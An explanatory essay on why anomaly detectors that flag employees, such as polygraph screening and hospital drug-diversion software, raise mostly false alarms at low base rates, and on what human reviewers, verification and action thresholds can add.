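# Human review of error-prone anomaly detectors that affect people's jobs

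## Why detectors of rare events raise mostly false alarms, and what a human reviewer can add

An anomaly detector is a rule, a statistic or a trained model that marks records or people as unusual enough to look into. Hospitals run detectors on drug-cabinet logs to find staff who steal opioids. Haulage firms use cameras in cabs to spot drivers who are nodding off, delivery platforms look for fraudulent accounts, and unemployment agencies look for false claims. The detector's output, called a flag, means only that a record or person is unusual, but an employer or agency that acts on it can take away a person's job, licence or income. Many organisations therefore rely on a reviewer, a person who looks at the flag before or after the organisation acts on it, to catch the detector's mistakes.

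Drug theft, espionage and deliberate harm to patients are rare among staff. When a detector searches a large population for something rare, most of the people it flags have usually done nothing wrong, even if the detector is fairly accurate by the usual measures.

### From the base rate to the worth of a flag

The base rate is the share of all people or records checked that actually involve the event the detector looks for. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of innocent cases that it leaves unflagged; the remaining innocent cases are false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity describe how the detector behaves when the truth is already known. A manager who receives a flag does not yet know the truth, and so needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct.

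Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the four, and simple counting is enough to derive it here. Of everyone checked, the guilty make up a share equal to the base rate, and the detector flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Multiply the two to get the correct flags. The innocent make up a share of 1 − base rate, and the detector flags a fraction 1 − specificity of them. Multiply those to get the false alarms. Then divide the correct flags by all flags:

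positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of guilty people for each innocent one:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the flag is as evidence. A detector with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 84 percent has a likelihood ratio of 5, so its flag multiplies the odds of guilt by five. That is a large change if the odds were even, but odds of one to a thousand rise only to one to two hundred.

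### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence on lie-detector tests by a committee of the US National Academies, provides a worked example. The polygraph is an anomaly detector that records heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating while a person answers questions. Alan Saquella, a certified examiner interviewed for Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025), expects everyone to be nervous and looks for a deviation from that norm. Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent who has run about 1,200 tests, added that a reaction does not necessarily mean the person is lying.

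The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, taking a test rather more accurate than it expected a real polygraph to be, based on the research. It calculated how many spies and other employees would fail at two settings, which it called "suspicious" and "friendly". The first two rows below are the committee's figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Suspicious setting | Friendly setting |
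|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| Specificity | 84.0% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Innocent people failed per spy caught | about 200 | about 20 |

At the suspicious setting, 199 of every 200 people who fail are innocent. The friendly setting cuts false alarms by a factor of forty, but 39 of the 41 people who fail are still innocent, and eight spies pass and go back to work. Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. The friendly setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing all 10,000 without testing anybody would be right 99.9 percent of the time. For even half of the people who fail to be spies, a test with 80 percent sensitivity could raise only eight false alarms among 9,990 innocent people, which requires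 a specificity above 99.9 percent.

The National Research Council calculated that if the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold for failing. It found that the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty, matters far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold. The number of innocent people who fail for each guilty person who fails is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when one in two is. So a detector's good record among people already under suspicion is weak evidence that it will work well on all employees.

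Nobody knows the base rate in a screening programme, and the 1 in 1,000 used in the example may well be too high. The committee pointed to one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one in 20,000 people who failed the test at the suspicious setting would be a spy. The rate also depends on what counts as the event. Letting something secret slip to a spouse is presumably far more common than espionage, so a programme that counts detecting either one as a success will look much better than one that counts only spies.

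Passing the test is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. At the friendly setting, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or 0.08 percent, compared with 0.1 percent of everyone tested. The committee nonetheless found that many federal officials believed passing "cleared" a person. It thought several agencies were in practice using friendly settings, because so few people failed. Of the 8,784 counterintelligence examinations that the Defense Department reported in 2001, 290 produced a significant response or substantive information. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed all three tests at such a setting if he had taken three in 15 years.

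The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to justify relying on it for employee screening, though it might deter some people and draw admissions from others. US agencies still use it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that tests every few years are standard for keeping a clearance in the intelligence community. By September 2026, investigators looking for leaks had tested roughly 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff (Loving, 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*).

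Software can make this worse by checking people more often. An employee takes a polygraph every few years, whereas a program may go through everyone's records each month. Suppose it has the friendly setting's false-alarm rate, about 0.4 percent a month. If each month's errors fell at random, nearly four in ten innocent employees would be flagged at least once within ten years. In practice, the errors will cluster, because someone whose job or habits trigger a flag in March will probably trigger another in April. A smaller group of innocent people will therefore be flagged repeatedly, and a manager who sees five flags on one name may mistake them for five separate pieces of evidence.

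### Events that are hard to verify

False alarms would matter less if verification were cheap, where verification means finding out, from evidence other than the flag, whether the event happened. Medicine often has a second test for this. Mammograms produce many false positives, but a biopsy settles most of them, and the harm to a woman who gets the all-clear is usually limited to worry and the removal of some tissue. The National Research Council found no more accurate test to give people who fail a polygraph. The only second stage available is a detailed investigation, which is slow and expensive and may not settle the question.

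Several events that employers look for share this difficulty. Some leave no physical trace. A nurse who signs out an opioid dose and keeps half of it can leave the same log entry as a nurse who gave the patient all of it, and by the time anyone asks, the patient's body has broken the drug down. People who commit these acts also have a motive to hide them and can learn what the detector looks for. Polygraph examinees can deliberately alter every measured signal, and the committee worried that the most serious spies had the best reasons and resources to practise.

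The same record can also have an innocent explanation. A nurse whose patients have just had surgery will withdraw more opioids than colleagues on a quieter ward. A truthful person who fears that the examiner will not believe them may show the same racing heart as a liar. Reviewing the record more carefully does not help in such cases, because it fits both the innocent and the guilty explanation. Sometimes the event itself is poorly defined. Examinees who are asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may think they are lying when they are telling the truth, and the committee found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers.

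When nobody can verify an alarm, the person it flagged tends to remain under suspicion. The National Research Council cites an earlier commission's account that the CIA at one time had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, although nobody had found them guilty and they had no way to prove their innocence.

Poor verification also corrupts what an organisation believes about its own detector. Verification bias is the error in measured accuracy that arises when only flagged cases are investigated. Go back to the suspicious setting and suppose that investigators look into all 1,606 people who failed, never make a mistake, and leave the rest alone. They find eight spies. The two who passed remain unknown, so the agency's books show eight spies and eight caught, a sensitivity of 100 percent where the truth is 80. (Medical researchers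 who drop unverified patients from the sums get a second error, a specificity that is too low, because the patients they drop are mostly healthy people whom the test rightly passed.)

The textbook remedy, investigating a random sample of the people who weren't flagged as well, works poorly when events are rare. A tenth of those who passed is 839 people, and four times out of five a sample of that size will include neither of the two missed spies. The agency will then have paid to investigate 839 people it had no reason to suspect, and will still believe its detection rate is 100 percent.

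More subtly, a flag can help produce its own confirmation. Mauriello told Michigan Public that the polygraph works best at getting people to confess or disclose something, often before the examiner has attached the sensors. Suppose an examiner presses only those who fail. A guilty person who fails may confess, and a researcher can then record a confirmed success for the test. But nobody presses a guilty person who passes, so the test's mistake never enters the data. Partly for reasons like this, the committee judged that field studies were highly likely to overstate the polygraph's accuracy.

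### Four places for a human

Putting a "human in the loop" is the common answer to error-prone software, but it doesn't specify what the human should do. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law regulates such arrangements, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles, including correcting the machine, justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking the blame, and serving as proof that something has been done. They argue that unless policymakers state the role, nobody can tell whether adding the human has helped. For detectors of rare misconduct, it is useful to sort reviewers by where they come in the process, because that determines what they can see and how much harm they can still prevent.

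A reviewer can prevent the most harm by checking flags before anyone acts on them, but how much depends on whether the reviewer has new evidence. Suppose a reviewer checks the 1,606 employees who failed the polygraph against travel, bank and computer records, which the polygraph didn't use, and the check implicates half of the spies and 2 percent of the innocent. This gives a likelihood ratio of 25. About 36 people remain under suspicion, four of them spies, so the probability of guilt rises from 0.5 percent to 11 percent. The check clears some 1,566 innocent people, but it also clears four spies. Together with the two who passed the polygraph, that makes six of the ten spies missed, because a second stage always loses some sensitivity. A reviewer who has only the polygraph chart can add little beyond correcting scoring errors, because the flag is already based on that chart. A second look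 therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely changes the odds.

At ten hours a case, reviewing 1,606 cases would take one person about eight working years. An organisation that has budgeted for only one working year will get reviews that are less thorough than the check just described.

Having a human review decisions only on appeal, after they take effect, takes less work because only contested decisions need a hearing. People who appeal may also bring evidence that no one else has, such as a doctor's letter or a colleague who saw the dose given. But by then they have lost the job or the pay, and in practice they often have to disprove an event that nobody can verify. People who do not know they can appeal, or cannot afford to, never reach the reviewer. A low number of successful appeals could therefore equally mean that the detector is accurate or that the appeals process is inaccessible.

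Someone who monitors the overall error rate counts flags, tracks their outcomes, and has the detector reset or switched off when too few prove right, but does not decide individual cases. Reviewers who see only single cases cannot do this, because one false alarm looks like bad luck until a tally shows that most alarms are false. The Energy Department had material for such a tally. The committee understood that further investigation there almost always cleared employees who had reacted to the polygraph, except where they had made admissions during the examination. The monitor is also best placed to order a random check of unflagged cases, which may catch some that the detector missed, and to ask how the "confirmed" cases were established.

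Lastly, human reviewers can supply the labels that a detector learns from, which record which past cases were real. A new detector can then learn the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers had approved all 1,606 failures, the training data would label 1,606 people as spies when only eight were, and a new model trained on those data would learn to imitate the old test. Its close agreement with the reviewers would not show that it was accurate. The data would also have verification bias, because any spies the old detector missed would be labeled innocent.

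Human reviewers at these points can still add nothing. In nominal review, a person approves the output without the time, evidence or authority to reject it. Laws on automated decisions try to rule this out, though their wording varies. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore or dismiss alarms after many false ones. Psychologists have studied both tendencies in experiments. Crootof and colleagues note that automation often leaves people with the tasks they are worst at, such as sustained vigilance.

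Automation bias leads reviewers to accept flags too readily, while alarm fatigue leads them to dismiss flags too readily. Because almost all flags at the suspicious setting are false, a reviewer who dismisses every one unread will be right 99.5 percent of the time. An employer who grades reviewers by how often they are right cannot tell that reviewer from a careful one, and may well prefer the faster worker.

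Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily help. The National Research Council observed that when several examiners judge a polygraph chart independently, their errors tend to cancel out when their judgments are averaged. If each examiner sees the previous verdict first, they agree more, and the final decision is probably less accurate. The same presumably holds for a reviewer who sees the detector's score before reading the case file.

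### How sure is sure enough

Even a careful reviewer ends up with a probability, and has to decide whether it is high enough to do something. Call it p. Let B be the benefit of acting when the person is guilty, and C the harm of acting when the person is innocent, both measured against doing nothing. Acting yields B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it does more good than harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranged, the rule is to act if

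p > C ÷ (B + C)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends on the action, not the detector, so the same flag can justify one response but not another.

Suppose the harm of dismissing an innocent employee is 100 and the benefit of removing a spy is 1,000. Dismissal is then justified only if the chance that the employee is a spy is at least 100 ÷ 1,100, or 9.1 percent. After a failed polygraph, that chance is 0.5 percent at the suspicious setting and 4.9 percent at the friendly one, so neither result justifies dismissal. A discreet check of records the employer already holds might do an innocent person a harm of only 1 and have a benefit of 500 when the person is a spy, since it exposes only half of the spies. The threshold for the check is 1 ÷ 501, or 0.2 percent, so a failure at either setting justifies it.

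The committee made a similar recommendation, by different reasoning. It wrote that if agencies screened with the polygraph at all, they should treat a failure only as a trigger for detailed investigation and never as a basis for personnel action. The Energy Department has a weaker rule. As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on use of polygraph examination results* bars the department from taking an adverse personnel action "solely" on the basis of a significant response. The protection this gives largely depends on how the department combines the polygraph with its other information. When the committee asked about this, it could find no written standard there or at any other agency, and officials told it first that the manual was privileged and later that it was still in preparation. For the department's own employees, the Code of Federal Regulations also counts a suspension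 as adverse only if it lasts more than 14 days.

After the records check, 36 people remain, each with an 11 percent probability of being a spy. That is above the 9.1 percent threshold for dismissal, so under the formula the employer would dismiss all 36, of whom 32 are innocent. But the formula compares dismissal only with doing nothing. The employer could instead withdraw these people's access to secrets and keep paying them while it investigates. Compared with that option, immediate dismissal prevents only the damage a spy without access could still do in the meantime. If that damage is set at 50 and the harm to an innocent person stays at 100, the threshold rises to 67 percent. Dismissal therefore requires stronger evidence when the interim measure protects the employer and the employee better.

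A more basic objection is that nobody can supply reliable values for B and C. The National Research Council declined to recommend a numerical cost-benefit analysis of polygraph policy because the estimates were too weak and reasonable people disagreed about how to weigh morale at a laboratory against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. It was still willing to rank the harms. Wrongly turning away a nuclear physicist is probably worse, for both the government and the applicant, than wrongly turning away a baggage screener, because the screener can more easily find other work and is easier to replace.

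That seems right about the numbers, but one can also use the formula to work out what values a decision implies, which doesn't require agreeing on them first. Acting on a flag is worthwhile only if B ÷ C exceeds the number of false alarms per correct flag. An agency that dismisses people for failing at the suspicious setting is therefore behaving as though removing one spy were worth more than the careers of about 200 loyal employees. It may be prepared to defend that ratio for espionage, but a hospital that dismissed staff in the same way, with an equally good detector and equally rare thieves, would have to defend it for stolen painkillers.

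## Software that looks for drug theft by hospital staff: what its accuracy figures measure

Drug diversion is the theft of medicines, usually opioids, by staff of a health facility. Hospitals lose the value of the drugs, and the theft can also leave patients in pain or infected. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* cites a federal count of at least 13 outbreaks linked to diversion since 1985, with more than 200 infections, mostly of hepatitis C.

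Hospital staff used to look for theft by comparing records by hand. Alex Rodriguez, a data analyst at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, estimated in Digital Health Insights' *AI is making drug diversion easier to detect and address* (2024) that this covered perhaps 15 percent of transactions. Software can cover nearly all of them. Two products dominate the US market, according to CBS News: ControlCheck, which the company Bluesight sells to more than 1,500 hospitals, and Sentri7, from the Dutch company Wolters Kluwer. When Bastow, Borrelli and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices*, questioned 66 people who monitor diversion in US hospital pharmacies, 71 percent said they used such software. (The authors work for BD, which sells a rival product.)

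### How the software turns records into a score

The software works from records that hospitals keep anyway. A locked dispensing cabinet logs who took out which drug and when, and the patient's electronic record shows how much a nurse gave. If the dose is smaller than the vial, the nurse discards the rest, usually with a second clinician signing as witness, and records it as waste. Unused drugs go back as returns. For each withdrawal, the software checks whether the amounts balance:

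amount taken out = amount given + amount wasted + amount returned

If the two sides differ, the transaction has a variance. The software can also compare the cabinet log with the employee time clock to check whether the person was on shift. It can trace stock back through the pharmacy to the wholesaler. It then scores each transaction's risk by timing, quantity and handling, and compares people with colleagues who do similar work. Sentri7 tracks about 60 such risk factors. A hospital reviewer sees the transactions and people with the highest scores.

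These systems were not built to work together, so much of the effort goes into matching their records. The same drug may have different identification numbers in the cabinet and the patient record, and a nurse may appear under her married name in one and her maiden name in the other. When the match fails, a drug that the patient received appears to be missing. Karen Kobelski, a Wolters Kluwer executive, acknowledged to Digital Health Insights that mismatched labels can produce false positives, with consequences for the person wrongly accused. She said the company tries to prevent them by mapping drug names to common standards and ruling out inconsistencies.

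Most of the variances the software finds are paperwork problems. Bluesight's *2025 Diversion Trends Report* (2025) covers 266 million transactions at 1,159 hospitals since 2018. About 16 million of them, or 6 percent, had a variance. When hospital staff recorded the reason for a variance, they attributed 48 percent to incorrect documentation, such as the wrong patient or amount, 32 percent to late entries and 19 percent to missing ones. They had reviewed and closed 63 percent of all variances, failed to reconcile 8 percent and not yet reviewed the other 29 percent.

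Hospital customers described other innocent causes in *Drug Diversion Monitoring 2023* (2023), by KLAS, a firm that surveys users of health software. One nurse may take a drug out and another give it. A nurse may delete an entry, and the software cannot interpret the deletion. A dose may require vials of different strengths. An operation may last twelve hours, so someone in theatre appears to have held on to a drug for a suspiciously long time.

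### Where the 96.3 percent comes from

The main published accuracy claim for this kind of software comes from Knight, May and colleagues (2022), *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*. They tested Flowlytics, now part of Sentri7, on data from ten hospitals in four health systems. Knight, the lead author, and May worked for Invistics, which then owned Flowlytics, and three of the other four authors worked for hospital systems in the study.

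This kind of model learns from examples already labelled as high or low risk. The team held back its known theft cases for a later test, so it needed another source of labels. It first had experienced investigators rank the warning signs in a survey, and used their answers to label transactions. The resulting model looked very accurate, but the team recognised that this was largely because it had learned to reproduce the survey. The team then replaced the survey with a rule that labelled transactions in the 98th percentile, presumably of the risk score, as high-risk.

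In each round, the team trained the model on 60 percent of the transactions in a sample and tested it on the other 40 percent. Measured against the labels, the model at its best had an accuracy of 96.3 percent, a sensitivity of 96.6 percent and a specificity of 95.9 percent.

The 96.3 percent measures how well the model reproduces a rule its developers chose, not how often it is right about theft, because the labels did not record whether anyone had stolen anything. If the team had set the threshold at the 90th percentile instead of the 98th, the labels on 8 percent of transactions would have changed with no change in who had stolen drugs, and the model might have matched the new labels just as well. Knight and colleagues called the 98th percentile a reasonable initial threshold and planned to look for a better one.

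The figures have been repeated without this context. *Perioperative Opioid Usage Monitoring and Waste*, a 2024 review, gives the method's accuracy, specificity and sensitivity as more than 95 percent, right after a sentence about detecting known thefts. A hospital manager who read that would reasonably conclude that the software is wrong about fewer than one nurse in twenty.

### Twenty-two known thieves and half a million flags

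The second part of the study involved real thefts. The team loaded 8 to 24 months of old records into the software, covering 27.9 million transactions by about 20,800 clinicians (19,037 nursing, 1,047 pharmacy and 712 anaesthesia staff). These included 22 nurses whose thefts the hospitals had already uncovered by other means, though the researchers running the test did not know which nurses they were. For all 22, the software's first high-risk flag was dated before the hospital had begun to investigate. The median lead was 74 days and the mean 160, with a range of 7 to 579 days.

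This result is less impressive than it sounds because the software appears to have raised so many flags. If it flagged the top 2 percent of transactions, as the 98th-percentile rule implies, it raised about 557,000 flags, or 27 for every clinician in the study. If its 95.9 percent specificity also held in the old records, it flagged 4.1 percent of the remaining transactions as well, for a total of about 80 flags per clinician. With that many flags, nearly everyone who regularly handles opioids will eventually have one, including nearly every thief. A program that picked 2 percent of transactions at random would have a more than 98 percent chance of flagging a clinician with 200 transactions at least once, and the average clinician in the study had more than 1,300.

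A program that flagged clinicians at random would also have been early. At Piedmont Healthcare, which supplied nine of the 22 cases, it would have flagged the average clinician about once every two weeks. If all nine nurses had worked there since the records began in January 2015, its median lead over the hospital's investigators would have been more than 500 days, compared with 291 days for the software. A program can get a long lead time by flagging everybody, so lead time alone does not show whether it is skilled at detecting theft.

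The software flagged one Piedmont nurse at 12:36 a.m. on January 1, 2015, when the records had barely begun, and three more of the nine within the next three weeks. This pattern would also appear if the software flagged almost everyone almost all the time. Knight and colleagues remark that with older data the first of these detections might have come even sooner, but the study does not establish when each nurse began to steal, so some of the first flags may have come before the first theft.

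All of this is only an illustration, because the paper does not report how many innocent clinicians the software flagged. Some evidence also favours the software. It first flagged the other five Piedmont nurses between March 2015 and April 2017. Unless they were new to the hospital, random flagging would probably have picked them out sooner, so the software may have concentrated its flags on fewer people. Investigators also look at patterns over time and would not normally act on a single flag, but in that case the first flag is the wrong date to count from.

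Knight and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that they "tested sensitivity, not specificity", that 22 cases is a small number, and that they want a version that raises fewer alerts. Even the sensitivity is uncertain, because a detector that misses one thief in eight would still catch all 22 about one time in twenty. The hospitals had already caught all 22 by older methods, so the test doesn't measure how well the software detects thieves who leave less evidence. This is the verification bias described earlier.

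A more modest result, the time users reported saving on each check, may matter more to staff under suspicion because faster checks make it easier to clear someone. Users reported that checking one clinician's cabinet and patient records took 10 to 30 minutes with the combined data, compared with 4 to 20 hours by hand. The study did not time these checks independently, but a large time saving is plausible when a computer matches the records.

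### The same detector at two base rates

Hospitals discipline people rather than individual transactions, so what matters to a nurse is how often a flag on a person is correct. Suppose software that flags people had a sensitivity and a specificity of 95 percent each. A reader might take roughly those values from the published figures, although nobody has shown that any product achieves them.

The three health systems that reported cases employed 11,541 nurses, of whom 22 were known to have stolen drugs, a base rate of 0.19 percent. The detector would flag 21 of the 22, along with 5 percent of the other 11,519 nurses, or 576 people. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged nurses who were known thieves, would be 21 out of 597, or about 3.5 percent.

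Now suppose that 10 percent of staff steal drugs. Of 10,000 people, 1,000 are thieves and the detector flags 950 of them, along with 450 of the 9,000 who are innocent. The positive predictive value is 950 out of 1,400, or about 68 percent. The same software now produces about one false flag for every two correct ones, compared with 27 false flags for every correct one before.

### How many staff steal drugs?

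Nobody knows which base rate is closer to the truth. The 0.19 percent figure counts only thieves whom the hospitals caught, so it is almost certainly too low. The 10 percent figure is less well supported than its familiarity suggests. Knight and colleagues cite studies that found roughly 10 percent of US healthcare workers abusing controlled substances, about the same share as in the general population, but many people who abuse drugs don't get them from a hospital.

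Estimates of how many staff steal drugs vary widely. *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals*, a 2026 letter about anaesthetists, gives a prevalence of 1 to 8 percent and adds that staff underreport theft. According to CBS News, the Healthcare Diversion Network, a non-profit, estimates that as many as 15 percent of healthcare workers steal drugs, but this counts everyone who has done so at least once. A detector that reads this year's records can only find people who are stealing this year. If 15 percent of staff stole at some point in a 30-year career, each for a single year, only 0.5 percent would be stealing in any given year.

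The table applies the same hypothetical detector to 10,000 staff at each of these rates.

| Share of staff stealing | Where the rate comes from | Thieves flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | Known cases in Knight and colleagues | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 0.5% | 15% over a career, one year each | 48 | 498 | 9% |
| 1% | Low end of the range for theft | 95 | 495 | 16% |
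| 8% | High end of the range for theft | 760 | 460 | 62% |
| 10% | Drug abuse, read as theft | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 15% | Theft at least once | 1,425 | 425 | 77% |

National totals don't narrow the range much. Wolters Kluwer's *The State of Drug Diversion Report* (2025) gives 37,000 diversion incidents a year in US facilities, but the article it links to describes 37,000 thieves, a number that John Burke, president of a diversion-prevention association, extrapolated from facilities in Ohio. In the survey for the same report, 81 percent of 200 hospital leaders said diversion happens often and mostly goes unreported. Bluesight found that 34 percent of hospital staff knew of at least one colleague who had stolen opioids, but many people can know of the same colleague, so this figure can't be converted into a rate of theft. Wolters Kluwer and Bluesight also both sell more software if theft is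 common.

### What hospitals find when they follow up the flags

The nearest thing to a published false-alarm rate comes from Bluesight's records of what its customers' investigations found.

| What prompted the investigation | Investigations, 2018 to 2024 | Confirmed, of those closed |
|---|---|---|
| Software flag | 17,466 | 5% |
| Routine surveillance | 13,879 | 2% |
| Report by a patient or colleague | 1,329 | 30% |
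| Self-report | 318 | 9% |

Nineteen of every twenty closed investigations that began with a software flag ended without a confirmed theft, and they took 63 days on average. Someone at the hospital had already judged each of these cases worth opening. A year earlier, Bluesight's *Diversion Trends Report 2024* (2024) gave a confirmed share of 6 percent, based on about half as many investigations.

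This 5 percent is close to the 3.5 percent calculated above, but it does not establish that the low base rate is right, because it measures confirmed cases, which may differ from actual thefts. Bluesight counts a case as confirmed if the hospital formally reported it as diversion or disciplined the person after an internal investigation. This definition could include a nurse disciplined for careless charting, and it excludes every thief against whom the hospital could prove nothing. A low figure might therefore mean that most flagged staff are innocent or that most thieves get away.

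However, if 68 percent of the people investigated after a flag really were thieves, hospitals would be failing to confirm theft by about 13 of every 14 of those thieves. That is a very high failure rate for investigators who confirm 30 percent of the cases reported by patients and colleagues. Those cases may be easier to prove, for instance because a colleague noticed slurred speech and the hospital could order a drug test. More likely, though, theft is rarer than 10 percent, or the software is less accurate than 95 percent, or both.

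Bluesight emphasises a different comparison, that flagged cases are three times as likely to end in confirmation as routine reviews. This may well understate what the software contributes, because the 2024 report describes routine surveillance as a review of "top providers", who already stood out in some way. If the routine reviews had covered a random sample of staff, the comparison would be a fair estimate of how much evidence a flag adds. Moving from 2 to 5 percent multiplies the odds by only 2.6, whereas a flag from a detector with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity would multiply them by 19.

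The company's newest figures are harder to interpret. According to Bluesight's *The 2026 Diversion Trends Report* (2026), software alerts now trigger 83 percent of investigations, up from 53 percent in the previous report. Reports from patients (39 percent) and colleagues (18 percent) still have the highest confirmation rates. The running total of confirmed cases rose by 432, to 1,949, after rising by 712 the year before. Bluesight suggests that theft may be becoming less common or harder to carry out undetected.

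In *The Illusion of Diversion Data*, on Bluesight's blog, Rosenberg reports that two members of the company's clinical strategy team argued in 2026 that a rise in confirmed cases usually means better detection, not more theft. By the same reasoning, a fall could mean worse detection. They also pointed out that hospitals lose real cases at every stage of an investigation. The other 95 percent are therefore not proven false alarms. They advise adjusting the thresholds after each false positive and testing an innocent explanation alongside the guilty one.

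Customers' experiences vary widely. One Invistics customer told KLAS that the software had "a lot of false positives" and wasted much of the staff's time, though a new version looked better. Another had caught thieves with it. A Bluesight customer said there were far fewer false positives than in earlier reports. One customer had never caught anyone with the software, and a different one had seen people quickly jump thousands of places in the risk ranking with nothing in the records to explain it. Several customers of different vendors said the software mostly uncovered bad habits, which they found useful. KLAS interviewed only eight organisations that used Invistics and 32 that used Bluesight, and it does not claim that they are a random sample. Two years later, KLAS's *Drug Diversion Monitoring 2025* (Tate, Merrell and Calder, 2025) reported that Bluesight's customers frequently detected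 diversion and, based on limited data, that Wolters Kluwer's product needed intensive manual work.

Wolters Kluwer says on its website that expert clinicians regularly validate the risk factors behind Sentri7's alerts and that customers spend less time and money investigating false positives, but it gives no false-positive rate. After Tennessee's nursing board found that Sentri7 had failed to detect missing fentanyl at the Erlanger hospital in Chattanooga, a spokesperson told CBS News that the company remained "confident in our software". Hospitals do not have to disclose that they use such software or report its malfunctions to anyone, so outsiders cannot check the company's claims.

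## What hospitals do with a drug-theft alert

A high risk score affects a nurse only if someone at the hospital decides to look into it. The 2016 edition of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) guidelines covers who should then investigate, when a hospital should cut off a suspect's access to drugs, and which authorities it should tell. The guidelines leave much of the detail to each hospital, and software vendors have filled some of the gaps with their own advice.

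### From a score to a suspicion

In the hospitals that Knight and colleagues studied, the pharmacy department did most of the detecting and investigating, although most thefts took place in other departments. Pharmacy staff have to choose which scores to look at first. Wolters Kluwer's *Key stages of drug diversion investigations* (2026) advises a short-staffed hospital to concentrate on the two people in each unit with the most activity and the highest scores. This method selects two people from every unit, even if nobody there is stealing. In a hospital with 30 units of 40 people each, where 1 percent of staff steal, it would select 60 people. Only 12 people in the whole hospital would be thieves, so at least 48 of those selected would be innocent, however good the software is.

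The hospital then audits its drug records. Under ASHP guidelines, staff should explain any discrepancy as soon as possible, preferably by the end of the shift. If they cannot, they should refer it to the pharmacy, which should resolve it with the ward's managers within 24 to 72 hours. If that fails, the hospital should treat the discrepancy as a possible theft and investigate.

According to New (2015), in *Investigating Institutional Drug Diversion*, an investigator then checks whether the chart records the dose and compares the cabinet log with the patient's pain scores, vital signs, and previous need for pain relief. The investigator also compares the timing. New, a nurse and lawyer who advises hospitals on drug theft, considers it a strong sign of theft when a nurse regularly charts doses as given before taking them from the cabinet.

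The suspect recorded much of this evidence, since the nurse who gives a dose usually charts both the dose and the patient's pain. The software may also have used the same entries to compute the score, in which case rereading them adds little. ASHP recommends some checks that don't have this weakness. Nurse managers can ask patients whether they received their medicine and whether it worked, compare the amount a patient got with what colleagues gave on the next shift, and have a laboratory test discarded drugs. Wolters Kluwer suggests checking door-badge records and camera footage. Any of these checks can clear someone as well as incriminate them, though a patient who was sedated at the time will be a poor witness.

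The investigator also compares the person with colleagues. New writes that suspicion often begins when someone is a statistical outlier among peers, which the software's score already measures. Wolters Kluwer illustrates the next step with "Jeff", a hypothetical employee in a heart-catheter unit whose score is low. Over 90 days, an investigator notices 20 unexplained alerts for discarding a full dose, other lapses in practice, and use of fentanyl and a sedative only slightly above that of his peers. His file also mentions recent knee surgery. The company makes the fair point that a reviewer who relied on the score would have missed him. But the surgery is weak evidence, because many honest employees also have operations.

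The behavioural signs that New describes have the same problem. According to New, staff who steal drugs often arrive early, stay late, volunteer for overtime, offer to medicate colleagues' patients and win awards. A manager might describe an excellent nurse the same way. These signs raise the odds of guilt only to the extent that thieves show them more often than other staff do, and New gives no figures for that.

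At this point the hospital decides whether the alert reflects a possible theft or what Wolters Kluwer calls a practice issue, which training can fix. *Drug Diversion Prevention* (Dillon, 2014) describes the process at the Mayo Clinic, where a coordinator runs the preliminary investigation and a response team meets within 24 hours. The team, which includes the suspect's manager and someone from human resources, weighs the evidence and recommends further monitoring, an interview or immediate intervention. ASHP wants people from outside the suspect's department to take part as well, so that a supervisor's bias does not influence the result.

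### The interview and the drug test

A nurse may not know about any of this until the interview. In Wolters Kluwer's *How to conduct effective interviews* (2025), Russ Nix, a former undercover narcotics agent, recommends giving the suspect minimal time to prepare, because less warning tends to produce more genuine reactions. The interviewer explains the reason for the meeting, lets the person account for what happened, and returns to the gaps in the story while watching for signs of deception.

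Questioning a suspect without warning makes it harder for a thief to prepare a story, but it also keeps an innocent nurse from preparing a defence. A nurse who has handled hundreds of doses since the one in question probably won't remember it, and forgetting looks much like having a gap in a false story. If she could see the log and the chart, she might work out which patient it was, who was on shift and which colleague gave the dose. ASHP's section on investigations includes no instruction to show the suspect this evidence. Hospitals could question the suspect without warning, then hand over the records and allow a few days for a written answer. They would lose little by doing so, because the suspect can't alter the electronic log in that time.

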